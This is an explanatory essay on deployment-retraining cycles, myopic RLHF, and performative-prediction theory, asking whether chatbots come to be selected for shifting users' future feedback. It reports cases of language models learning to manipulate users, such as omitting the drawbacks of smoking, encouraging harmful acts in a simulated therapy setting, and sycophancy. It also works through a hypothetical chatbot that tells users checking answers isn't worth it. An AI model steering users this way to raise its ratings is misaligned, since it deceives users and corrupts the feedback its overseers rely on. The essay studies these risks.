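# Deployment and retraining cycles: can myopically trained models come to be selected for influencing future feedback?

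## Myopic training and the cycle of deployment and retraining

Companies that run AI chatbots improve them partly by collecting people's reactions. Users rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and paid annotators choose the better of two answers. The company turns these reactions into a numerical score, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a high reward more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning, and the variant in which the reward comes from people's judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

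Such a reward depends on both the answer and the person who rates it. Developers hope the score will rise because the answers get better, but it would also rise if the raters became less demanding. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) raised the possibility that any system that learns from human feedback could improve its performance by altering people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

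Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced a case of it in simulation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, over several rounds on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user was undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking. Users who went ahead had a pleasant experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Over training, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which raised the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, but it shows how influencing the user can lead to higher ratings later in the same conversation, which the training procedure counted.

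### Training on immediate reward only

One way to block this is to stop the later ratings from counting. Myopic training credits an action only with its immediate reward and never with its effects on later interactions. In the usual notation, a learner that acts at time t maximises

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at time t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards matter. Myopic training sets γ to 0, and every term after the first vanishes. Ordinary RLHF for language models already comes close to this. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes it as a contextual bandit problem, a learning task in which each round has one situation, one action and one reward.

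Users of a hypothetical chatbot rate it with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Each version of the chatbot is a trained model, used from its deployment until the next retraining. Version 1 gets a thumbs up from 70% of the users who rate it. If it added to many of its answers a remark that checking such things is hardly worth the trouble, a few users would be irritated and approval would drop to 69%. But over the following weeks, users would stop checking and catch fewer errors, so version 2 would get 75% approval instead of 70%.

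The remark loses one point in the first period and gains five in the second. A learner that gave the second period a weight of γ would adopt the remark whenever 5γ is greater than 1, so for any γ above 0.2. With γ at 0, only the lost point counts, and training removes the remark. The figures are invented, and they matter less than the fact that version 1 takes the loss while version 2 gets the gain.

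Myopic training does not stop a model from learning to influence people when the influence is rewarded immediately. In another setting that Williams and colleagues built, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, and the conversation ended after one reply. The model still learned to encourage them, because these users rewarded encouragement right away. Shortening the horizon removes some reasons to influence people, but it can also introduce others. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a one-step learner chooses it and a learner with a longer horizon does not.

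OpenAI ran into this trade-off in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That may well reduce flattery, but a reward that includes long-term satisfaction is no longer myopic and loses some of the protection that myopia was supposed to provide.

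There is also a catch in the word "immediate". YouTube in 2016 chose each recommendation by the watch time it predicted for the whole session. Every choice looked one step ahead, yet the predicted number already included what the user would do afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* works through what happens when a company retrains such a system:

1. The company deploys a recommender that always picks the item with the highest predicted long-term score.
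2. It records the long-term scores that users in fact produce under that recommender.
3. It updates the predictor on those records and deploys a recommender that picks greedily by the new predictions.

Policy improvement is a standard reinforcement learning procedure that predicts the long-term results of each action under the current policy, then chooses the action with the best predicted result. Repeating this converges on the best long-term policy if the predictions are accurate enough. Accurate predictions are hard to get and real users keep changing, so an actual recommender may never reach that policy. Still, training is strictly myopic only if the reward leaves out later behaviour. A thumbs up on one answer meets this condition, but a reward based on whether the user came back the next week does not.

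### How the cycle works

Companies usually develop chatbots in a deployment-retraining cycle, in which they deploy a version, collect data from its users, train the next version on those data, and repeat. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle in unusual detail for Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which went through 15 versions.

Once a version is live, Meta logs millions of conversations along with users' reactions: thumbs up or down, emoji, written comments, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. Filters remove private and unsafe material, and a varied subset is sampled from the rest. Annotators then rank alternative replies in those conversations by how engaging they find them.

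The team trained a preference model on the rankings. This model scores replies as an annotator would and supplies the main part of the reward. The team also trained smaller models to predict users' reactions, and ended up using two of them, which predict a thumbs up and a continued conversation, to select training examples. The new chatbot first learns to imitate high-scoring replies and then goes through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage is close to the textbook myopic case, since it takes a fixed stretch of conversation and optimises only the final reply. The continuation signal reaches a little further, because it records what the user does next.

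Companies differ in what they pass from one version of a model to the next. Meta's fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) of Llama 3.1, so a new version inherits mostly data from the older one, including conversations the older one took part in. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, passes on the parameters. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects reactions to the current checkpoint of its coding model Composer, converts them into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters. It then tests for regressions and deploys the result.

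Under either arrangement, the new version also starts with the previous version's users. If using version 1 has led people to stop checking answers, version 2 will have users who don't check them, whatever its own parameters are.

People at the company decide whether to release a model, and they rely on tests. Meta's team evaluates several checkpoints offline, then runs a seven-day A/B test in which randomly chosen groups of users get either the new version or the current one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists similar checks for ChatGPT, including hands-on testing by experts and an A/B test. Before the GPT-4o update, some of those experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it within days. The release test can measure something different from the training reward.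 At Meta, training scores one reply, whereas the A/B test adds up a week of a user's behaviour.

Part of the cycle happens without any company designing it. People post the model outputs that worked for them, and later models train on the web pages where those outputs ended up. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, proved that this filtering amounts to reinforcement learning. The REINFORCE algorithm multiplies each output's effect on the parameters by its reward. If every output that users keep gets a reward of 1 and every output they discard gets 0, the discarded outputs have no effect, and the algorithm reduces to ordinary training on the outputs that users kept. The users' choice of what to share therefore acts as a reward, even though nobody specified one. Corrêa and colleagues tested the process on planning puzzles, with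 a program in place of the users, and after five rounds a small model solved more than twice as many puzzles as at the start.

### Influence, and an incentive to influence

Krueger and colleagues coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a model's future inputs or feedback that the model's own behaviour causes. It can happen in two ways. The chatbot may change which people use it, for instance if the users who like to check facts get annoyed and leave. Or it may change what a given user approves of, as when someone who used to check no longer does. Either change raises the approval rate, and neither makes the answers any better. (A branch of machine learning theory called performative prediction, which Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey, treats such shifts mathematically.)

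A shift of this kind is not bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of collisions: if it works, the collisions it predicts don't happen, and its data change for the best of reasons. The trouble starts when a model's score improves through a shift that nobody intended as a means of improving it. To say when that is likely, they separate several states of an incentive:

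- An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise performance. In the chatbot example the incentive to discourage checking is present, because ratings over the two periods are higher with the remark than without it.
- It is hidden if the training procedure would not teach the behaviour, even to a model with ample capacity and experience. Myopic training is an attempt to hide this incentive. The gain is still there, and the procedure doesn't count it.
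- It is revealed if the training procedure would teach the behaviour more often than chance.
- It is pursued if the model does in fact behave that way. A revealed incentive may go unpursued, because the model is too weak to find the behaviour, or the data are too few, or some other way of raising the score pays better.

The terms "hidden" and "revealed" describe the training procedure, so changing the procedure can change which term applies, even if the model's task and measure of success stay the same.

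Hiding an incentive does not prevent the behaviour it would encourage. Version 1 might tell users not to bother checking because it picked up the phrase from its training text. Myopic training would discourage the remark only if it lowers today's ratings, and only to that extent. Lacking an incentive to change people does not give a model an incentive to keep them as they are. Krueger and colleagues count this as an advantage, since people also change their minds in response to good arguments.

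A language model can strongly influence its users even when nothing rewards it for doing so. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model in which a language model and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity, and none of them gains anything by changing another's opinion. The language model learns from the users' opinions with trust λ₁, and the users learn from the language model with trust λ₂. Each user treats the language model as an independent source, although its view already includes theirs, so the users count their own evidence twice, and the language model then learns from their inflated confidence. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group never settles on the truth, and in simulations it converged with growing confidence on a false value. With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. Qiu and colleagues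 also looked at logs of real conversations and found lasting drops in the diversity of what users wrote after new GPT versions came out, though in some cases diversity rose. This evidence fits their account but doesn't establish it, since other things also change when a new version comes out.

The same separation appears in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), which treats text by earlier models as a model's own influence on its later training. Under the standard loss for language models, and with unlimited data, the next model simply reproduces the distribution of its training set, including whatever part of it earlier models wrote. The influence passes straight through, and at no point does the calculation ask whether it paid. (A fairly small share of good human data is enough to keep the process stable.)

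*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses a broader definition, under which there is an incentive to influence whenever every optimal policy changes people's preferences, compared with a system that does nothing. This definition includes side effects. For example, an objective that rewarded only random behaviour would count if that behaviour happened to shift what people want. The broad definition is useful for asking whether people will be affected at all, but the narrower one from Krueger and colleagues is better for working out what a training process favours.

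### Two questions about the cycle

The cycle of deployment and retraining could change users without favouring models because they change users. Users would then drift, perhaps a long way, but they might as easily become harder to please as easier to please. It would be more worrying if the cycle did favour models for changing users, because each round would then make the behaviour more common or more effective, bringing back what myopic training was supposed to remove.

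To tell the two apart, we can imagine that version 2 and all its successors collected their ratings from people who had never used an earlier version. If the remark about checking still became just as common over the generations, its effect on users was not sustaining it, but if the remark died out, that effect was the cause.

There is a reason to doubt that the cycle would favour the remark. The softened users reward whichever model comes next, whether or not that model makes the remark itself. For the remark to spread, something has to connect the models that make it with the benefit it brings. Several parts of the cycle might do so:

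- Plain retraining, where each version learns only from the data of the version before it. All the answers in those data come from the same period and the same softened users, so it is not obvious why answers with the remark should come out ahead.
- Pooled logs, where developers train on data from several versions at once. Ratings are higher in the periods after users have softened. If the remark was also common in those periods, an algorithm could credit the remark with the higher ratings.
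- Selection among models. Ordinary training is an inner loop, which adjusts one model. An outer loop compares trained models and decides which to keep or copy. If each candidate has its own users for a while, one that softened them early has the better score by the end, and Krueger and colleagues found in small simulations that an outer loop can make a myopic learner behave non-myopically.
- Release decisions, which work like an outer loop with people in it. A seven-day test can pick up a change in users that pays off by the sixth day. It will miss one that takes a month.
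- Competition between providers, the companies that train and deploy the models. If people use several chatbots, one provider may soften them and a rival collect the better ratings, which would weaken the connection. If the softened users stay where they are, the provider keeps the benefit and may grow at its rivals' expense.

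## Repeated risk minimization and when it converges

Theorists understand plain retraining better than any other part of the cycle. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) formalized it in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default and charges more interest if the estimate is high, which makes default more likely. They call such a prediction performative because it changes the outcome it predicts.

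The mathematics also covers models that don't predict anything. It requires only a model with adjustable parameters, a measure of error, and data that depend on the model in use, so it applies to a chatbot and its users. The main question is whether repeated retraining converges. If it does, we can study the resulting model and its users. Otherwise, each version may keep reversing the previous version's changes, or the model and its users may keep changing in one direction.

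### Risk on a model's own data

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and z for one piece of data, such as a conversation with its rating. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on z, so a low loss corresponds to a high reward. Ordinary machine learning assumes that z comes from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map D(θ), the distribution of data that results when a developer deploys the model with parameters θ. The performative risk is then the model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

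PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

Here θ does two jobs, since it determines both the data and the model's performance on them. The decoupled performative risk separates the two:

DPR(θ, φ) = average of ℓ(z; φ) over data z from D(θ)

DPR(θ, φ) is the loss that model φ would have on the data that model θ produced. While version 1 of a chatbot is live, its developer can estimate how version 2 would do on version 1's data, which is DPR(version 1, version 2). The developer learns PR(version 2) only by releasing version 2 and seeing how people respond.

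Repeated risk minimization trains each version to minimise loss on the data produced under the version before it:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises DPR(θₜ, θ)

Perdomo and colleagues also study a gradient version, repeated gradient descent, which takes one small step from the current parameters instead of training to the minimum:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (average of ∇ℓ(z; θₜ) over data z from D(θₜ))

The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the step size. Cursor's five-hour updates, which adjust the live model's parameters, look more like the gradient version. Meta's practice of restarting from a Llama checkpoint is closer to full minimization.

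Both procedures take the data as given, so neither favors a change to the model that would lower later losses only by changing the users. In this respect, repeated risk minimization is myopic training applied to whole versions of the model.

A performatively stable point is a model that is the best response to the data it produces. In symbols, θ_PS is stable if it minimises DPR(θ_PS, θ) over all θ, so retraining returns the same model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is easy to check, because a developer can deploy the model, retrain on the resulting data and see whether anything changes. (Performatively optimal points, the models with the lowest performative risk, are much harder to recognise, since one has to compare all models, each on its own data.)

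The basic theory assumes that D(θ) depends only on the model that is live now, so users respond to each version as if it were the first they had used. Real users who stopped checking answers under version 1 won't all start again as soon as version 2 arrives. The theory therefore fits best when each version stays up long enough for old habits to fade. Stateful performative prediction extends the theory by letting the data depend on the whole history of deployed models.

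### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has one adjustable parameter θ, the number of sentences of explanation it adds to an answer. Users differ in how much explanation they want, and they get used to what they receive. When the chatbot adds none, they want one sentence on average, and each sentence it adds raises that average by half a sentence. The amount a user wants, z, therefore has mean 1 + 0.5θ under D(θ). The loss is ½(z − θ)², half the squared gap between what the user wants and what the chatbot gives.

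The average of a squared gap is smallest at the mean, so retraining always sets θ to the average amount that users currently want:

| Version | Sentences added (θ) | Average that users then want | Distance of θ from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.9375 | 0.125 |

Over successive versions, the number of sentences the chatbot adds approaches 2. Each round of retraining halves the remaining distance, because the average number users want changes by half as much as the number the chatbot adds. When the chatbot adds two sentences, users want two on average, so further retraining doesn't change it. This point is the solution to θ = 1 + 0.5θ.

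### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in much more general cases, with any number of parameters. Their theorem uses a constant for each of three conditions:

- Smoothness (β): if a data point moves by one unit, the gradient of the loss changes by at most β. This limits how hard a change in the data can pull on the model. The definition sets the same limit on how fast the gradient changes with θ.
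- Strong convexity (γ, unrelated to the discount factor): as a function of θ, the loss curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is γ. Such a loss has a single minimum, and the larger γ is, the less a given pull can move it.
- Sensitivity (ε): changing the parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε. Perdomo and colleagues measure this with the earth mover's distance. If we picture each distribution as a pile of earth, this is the smallest average distance we would have to carry the earth to turn one pile into the other.

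Write G(θ) for the model that results from retraining on the data of model θ. The theorem states that, for any two models θ and θ′,

distance between G(θ) and G(θ′) ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance between θ and θ′

To see why, take two models a distance d apart. Sensitivity means their data differ by at most εd. Smoothness means the gradients of the average loss on the two sets of data differ by at most βεd. Strong convexity means this difference moves the minimum by at most βεd/γ.

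If εβ/γ is less than 1, retraining therefore brings any two models closer together. The Banach fixed-point theorem then implies that there is exactly one stable point and that retraining converges to it from any starting point. After t rounds, the model's distance from the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times its initial distance.

In the worked example, the gradient of ½(z − θ)² is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1. The sensitivity ε is 0.5, so εβ/γ is also 0.5, which matches the halving in the table. Getting within 0.01 of the stable point from a distance of 2 takes 8 rounds. If the ratio were 0.99, it could take more than 500 rounds, or decades for a company that releases a new version every few weeks.

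Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that nobody can improve this rate without further assumptions. They also found that older data can help retraining converge. In a somewhat different framework, they proved convergence for ratios up to about 1.155 when each version is trained on an even mix of data from the last two versions. The limit of 1 is still the standard condition for ordinary retraining, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) states it in the same form.

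For repeated gradient descent, the original paper's proof needed a stricter condition, ε below γ/(β + γ), even with tiny steps. In the worked example this limit is 0.5, equal to the sensitivity, so the proof doesn't apply, but small gradient steps would still converge to 2. Perdomo and colleagues left open whether gradient descent needs the stricter condition or only their proof does. Later work, which Farina and Perdomo (2026) summarise in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved that stochastic gradient descent also converges when εβ/γ is below 1.

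### A simulation of credit scoring

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank. From a public credit-scoring dataset, they took records of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan. The bank used logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict default from ten features. Applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they had.

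After each deployment, applicants adjusted these three features to lower their predicted risk, moving each feature by ε times the weight the model gave it. The adjustments did not change whether an applicant defaulted. The bank then retrained the model on the adjusted data.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. Gradient descent showed the same pattern but took longer. In a run with only two features, which made the path easy to plot, successive models swung back and forth when ε was large.

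The simulation also indicates how conservative the theorem is. Perdomo and colleagues added a penalty on large weights to make the loss strongly convex, with γ set to 1,000 divided by the number of people, about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the theorem covered only values of ε below about 0.027, and only one value they tried, 0.01, was that small. None of the values met their condition for gradient descent, which still converged for small ε. The theorem has to hold for the worst response that a given sensitivity allows, and these applicants' responses were not the worst case. The researchers chose how applicants would respond, so the simulation tests the mathematics but doesn't show how real borrowers behave.

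The bank in the simulation also treated its records as the whole population, whereas a real company retrains on a limited sample. In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) worked out the effect of limited samples for a family of problems that includes the worked example. If every version trains on the same number of fresh samples, N, the versions never quite settle. In the chatbot example, let σ² be the variance in how much explanation users want. The average squared distance from the stable point falls towards 4σ²/(3N) and stays there. With a standard deviation of one sentence and 100 users per round, the versions would keep varying around the stable point of 2 sentences by roughly 0.12 sentences. Kabra and Patel present this as a failure of retraining. Strictly speaking they are right, but for a company with millions of ratings per version,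 the variation in such a simple problem would be tiny.

### How retraining fails

The worked example stops converging if users respond more strongly. If each added sentence raises the amount they want by 1.5 sentences, the versions run 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing. If each added sentence instead makes them want one sentence less, the average they want is 1 − θ and the versions alternate between 0 and 1. A stable point exists at one half, but each retraining overshoots it. In this second case, εβ/γ is exactly 1.

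Data that the model cannot influence make retraining steadier. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) show that if a share α of the data comes from such a source, the contraction factor falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. Suppose 40% of the ratings in the runaway example come from people who never use the chatbot and want one sentence on average. The average over all raters is then 1 + 0.9θ, and retraining converges. However, it converges to ten sentences, so a stable model can still have changed its users a great deal.

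Lee and Zrnic also let the outside source change over time, which makes the stable point move. Retraining can follow it, with a delay, if the source changes slowly, but not if it changes fast and unpredictably.

Retraining can fail to converge even when the model has only a weak influence on the data. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equals εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so it is convex but not strongly convex. If θ is slightly positive, y is too, and retraining moves θ to −1, where the loss is lowest. That makes y negative, so the next retraining moves θ to +1. The model keeps alternating between the two extremes however small ε is, because the loss has no curvature and even a tiny change in y can move its minimum from one extreme to the other.

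A more realistic kind of failure comes from thresholds. Suppose a school uses a model to predict the probability that a student will fail, and gives extra help whenever the prediction is at least one half. For simplicity, suppose the help always works and every student fails without it. The model gives all students the same prediction θ, and its loss is the squared error.

1. A version that predicts 0 triggers no help, so every student fails, and retraining on these data gives a prediction of 1.
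2. The version that predicts 1 triggers help for everybody, so every student passes, and retraining gives a prediction of 0.

The versions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. This time there is no stable point, because any prediction of one half or more leads to data in which nobody fails, making 0 the best prediction, while any prediction below one half leads to data in which everyone fails, making 1 the best. This example, which Perdomo and colleagues gave in abstract form, violates the sensitivity condition for every finite ε, since an arbitrarily small change in the prediction, from just below one half to one half, switches everyone's outcome.

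Thresholds are common in practice. Farina and Perdomo cite research on public schools in Wisconsin, which assign support to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The students' graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. Doctors create a similar jump when they treat patients above a certain predicted risk.

Neural networks, including language models, generally don't meet the strong convexity condition, because their loss isn't even convex in the parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) get around this in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Many common losses, such as squared error, are strongly convex in the predictions even when they are not in the parameters. They prove that retraining then converges to a unique set of predictions, or close to it if the possible prediction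 functions don't form a convex set.

In exchange, they need a stricter form of sensitivity. They measure changes in the data by the χ² divergence, which is infinite unless the distributions cover the same possible data. Deploying a model may then make some kinds of data more or less common, but it can't produce kinds that never occurred before. This assumption is plausible for the case they had in mind, a classifier that screens social media posts, where people whose post is rejected change a few details and try again. It is much less plausible for a chatbot, whose users may start asking for things nobody asked for before. The convergence theorems are a useful guide to what drives retraining, but they don't show that retraining a language model on data from its users will converge.

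### Finding a stable model when influence is strong

When retraining fails to converge, a better search method might still find a stable model. In the example where the versions alternated around one half, anyone who knew how users respond could find the stable point with simple algebra. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues proved that at least one stable point exists whenever sensitivity is finite, the loss is continuous and convex, and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded convex set.

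Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a performatively stable point is PPAD-hard in general once εβ/γ exceeds 1. PPAD is a class of computational problems in which a solution certainly exists, usually by a fixed-point argument, but no known method finds it quickly in every case. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. A fast method for any PPAD-hard problem would give fast methods for the whole class.

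Finding a stable point can be hard even when the loss is half the squared distance between the parameters and the data, as in the worked example, and the data respond linearly. The difficulty comes from the number of parameters. With this loss, retraining sets the parameters to the average of the data, so G(θ) is the users' average response to θ. Anagnostides and colleagues can therefore choose a response that encodes a difficult fixed-point problem. To keep the influence only slightly above the limit, they mix the difficult function with a large share of the identity function, which leaves θ unchanged. A stable point of the mixture solves the original problem, and each round of retraining provides no more information than one evaluation of the difficult function would.

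Finding a stable point becomes hard abruptly once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. For an error of at most 0.001, the hardness proof already applies when εβ/γ is about 1.07, and the smaller the allowed error, the closer to 1 the hard cases begin. In a narrow range just above 1, efficient methods still work, though repeated risk minimization may fail.

Anagnostides and colleagues also proved a lower bound that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD. They consider methods that may propose any model and learn what retraining on its data would give. In the worst case, the number of trials any such method needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Together, these results rule out a general method that quickly finds a stable model however users respond. But they are all worst-case results, and real users may respond in ways that are easier to handle.

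### Random mixtures of versions

Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by allowing a mixture of models. Suppose a school keeps several models and picks one at random for each student. The student responds to that model's prediction, and the school pools the resulting data. The mixture is performatively stable if no single model has a lower average loss on the pooled data than the mixture does. It is δ-stable if no single model's average loss is lower by more than δ. When the mixture contains only one model, performative stability reduces to the original definition.

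They obtain such mixtures from online learning, a branch of machine learning in which a learner chooses parameters θₜ in each round t and then sees the loss for that round. After T rounds, the learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight:

Regret = Σ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓₜ(θ)

A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, even if an adversary picks each loss after seeing the learner's choice. One example is follow-the-leader with a strongly convex loss, which retrains in each round on all the data collected so far and picks the parameters with the lowest total loss. Another is online gradient descent, which takes a gradient step after every round.

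Farina and Perdomo proved that if the successive versions come from a no-regret algorithm, then an equal mixture of all T versions is δ-stable with δ = Regret/T. This holds for every distribution map, including maps with thresholds. The proof is short:

1. Pick any alternative model θ*. We want to show that, on the data the versions produce, the versions do almost as well as θ* on average.
2. In round t, the developer deploys θₜ and draws a sample zₜ from D(θₜ). The developer fixes θₜ before drawing the sample, so the gap between the losses of θₜ and θ* on this sample is right on average. It may come out too high or too low in a given round, but the expected error is zero.
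3. We can therefore replace the expected losses with the losses on the actual samples. The difference between the versions' total loss and that of θ* on these samples is at most the regret, by definition. Dividing by T gives the result.

Users' reactions affect only which samples the algorithm receives. A no-regret algorithm can handle samples chosen by an adversary, so it can also handle samples that depend on users' reactions, however strong or abrupt.

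Suppose the first version in the school example again predicts 0, but each later version trains on the data from all past rounds, weighted equally. Each later prediction is then the share of past rounds in which students failed. The predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half. Students fail in about half the rounds over the whole history, and no fixed prediction does better than one half on such data.

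Training only on the latest data gives no such guarantee. In the alternating sequence, every version is completely wrong about its own students, so the average loss is 1. A constant prediction of one half would have had a loss of 1/4 on the same data. Mixing the versions is therefore not enough, and the retraining process must also have low regret.

The guarantee covers the average over the history and implies little about the version now in use. Suppose the school deploys a version that predicts 1/2 for every student. Every student gets help and passes, so the best prediction for these students is 0. This version's prediction is therefore off by 1/2 on its own data, even though the mixture is nearly stable. If the school retrained on the latest data alone, it would go straight back to alternating. To use the guarantee, it would have to keep drawing at random from old and new versions, but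 most companies move their users to the newest one.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens to the users. It compares the versions with alternatives on data that the versions themselves produced, so it ignores whether an alternative would have left users as they were or made them easier to please. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to users who remember earlier versions, but the comparison is still with how well a fixed model would have fitted the data from the actual history.

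The guarantee may take many versions to become useful. For the school example, the standard bound for follow-the-leader gives δ = (1 + ln T)/T after T versions, which is about 0.25 after 15 versions and 0.008 after 1,000. Farina and Perdomo address this problem in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), noting that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy only a few dozen new models a year. Their faster method needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to d × log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters. They also prove that, when δ is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. Their method greatly reduces the number of deployments needed for a model with ten parameters, but a language model with billions of parameters would still need far more than any company could make.

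The same paper shows that averaging the parameters of a mixture's models gives a single stable model if εβ/γ is at most 1 and the mixture meets a slightly stronger form of stability. Above 1, averaging may not give a stable model. The existence of stable mixtures also depends on the loss being convex. For one simple nonconvex loss, Farina and Perdomo show that every mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the result for arbitrary users does not carry over to language models without further argument.

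## Stable points, optimal points and the effect that retraining ignores

When retraining converges, no other model would fit the stable model's users better. A different model might still have a lower loss, because it would have different users. Retraining doesn't search for the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss on the users it would itself have, because it leaves out the gradient term for the model's effect on its users.

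### The steering term

Let p_θ(z) be the probability density of the data point z under D(θ). The performative risk is then an integral in which θ appears twice:

PR(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz

The product rule gives one integral for each appearance:

∇PR(θ) = ∫ ∇ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p_θ(z) dz

Since ∇p_θ equals p_θ times ∇log p_θ, the second integral is also an average over the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, use this to write the gradient as a sum of two averages, both over data z from D(θ):

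∇PR(θ) = average of ∇ℓ(z; θ) + average of ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)

The first term measures how the loss changes if the model changes and the data stay the same. The second, the steering term, measures how the loss changes because the model changes the data. ∇log p_θ(z) is the direction in parameter space that makes z more common. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the steering term pushes the model to make high-loss data rarer and low-loss data more common. For a chatbot, that means more conversations with users who are easy to please. The steering term has the same formula as the gradient in the REINFORCE algorithm, with the users' reactions in place of the model's outputs and the loss in place of the reward.

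The name comes from a distinction in *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022). A company can improve its predictions by learning what people are like, or it can steer people towards behaviour that suits its objective.

Repeated risk minimization and repeated gradient descent both treat the data as fixed, so they drop the steering term. This is why, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, gradient descent of this kind can find only stable points. Plain retraining therefore doesn't aim to change people, and it neither rewards nor penalizes a model for changing them.

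In the earlier example of a chatbot that adds θ sentences of explanation, the omission doesn't change the end result, because the stable model is also the optimal one. Users want 1 + 0.5θ sentences on average, and if the spread around that average is fixed, both terms are zero at θ = 2.

Now suppose that longer explanations also divide users, so that the standard deviation of what they want is 0.5θ. Retraining still sets θ to the average, so it still converges to 2. But the performative risk is now

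PR(θ) = ½ [(1 − 0.5θ)² + (0.5θ)²]

which is lowest at θ = 1. The stable chatbot adds two sentences, exactly what users want on average, and its loss is 0.5 because they disagree so much. The optimal chatbot adds one sentence to users who want 1.5 on average. It gives the average user too little, but users are more alike, and the loss is only 0.25. Miller and colleagues give a similar example, in which the average is fixed and only the spread depends on the model.

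### A test problem with two targets

Krueger and colleagues designed a small prediction problem to test whether a training procedure would teach a model to influence the data it sees later. In each round, the model predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, both with mean zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is 0 if the model predicted more than 0.5 for y₂ in the previous round, and σ² otherwise. The loss is the squared error.

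The intended solution is to predict 0 for both numbers. A prediction above 0.5 for y₂ is worse, but it makes y₁ perfectly predictable one round later.

Krueger and colleagues don't work out when this trade pays, but it follows from their definitions. If we add the two squared errors, a model that always predicts (0, 0) has an expected loss of 1 + σ² in every round, once the effect of any earlier predictions has passed. A model that always predicts 0 for y₁ and just over 0.5 for y₂ pays an extra 0.5², or 0.25, on y₂ and eventually nothing on y₁, so its loss settles at about 1.25. Steering pays in the long run if σ² is greater than 0.25. With σ² = 1, the losses are:

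| Round | Always predict (0, 0) | Predict (0, just over 0.5) from round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 and later | 2 | 1.25 |

The extra loss comes one round before the gain, as it did with the chatbot that discouraged users from checking its answers. A learner with a discount factor of 0.5 would steer only if σ² were above 0.5, and a myopic learner would never steer.

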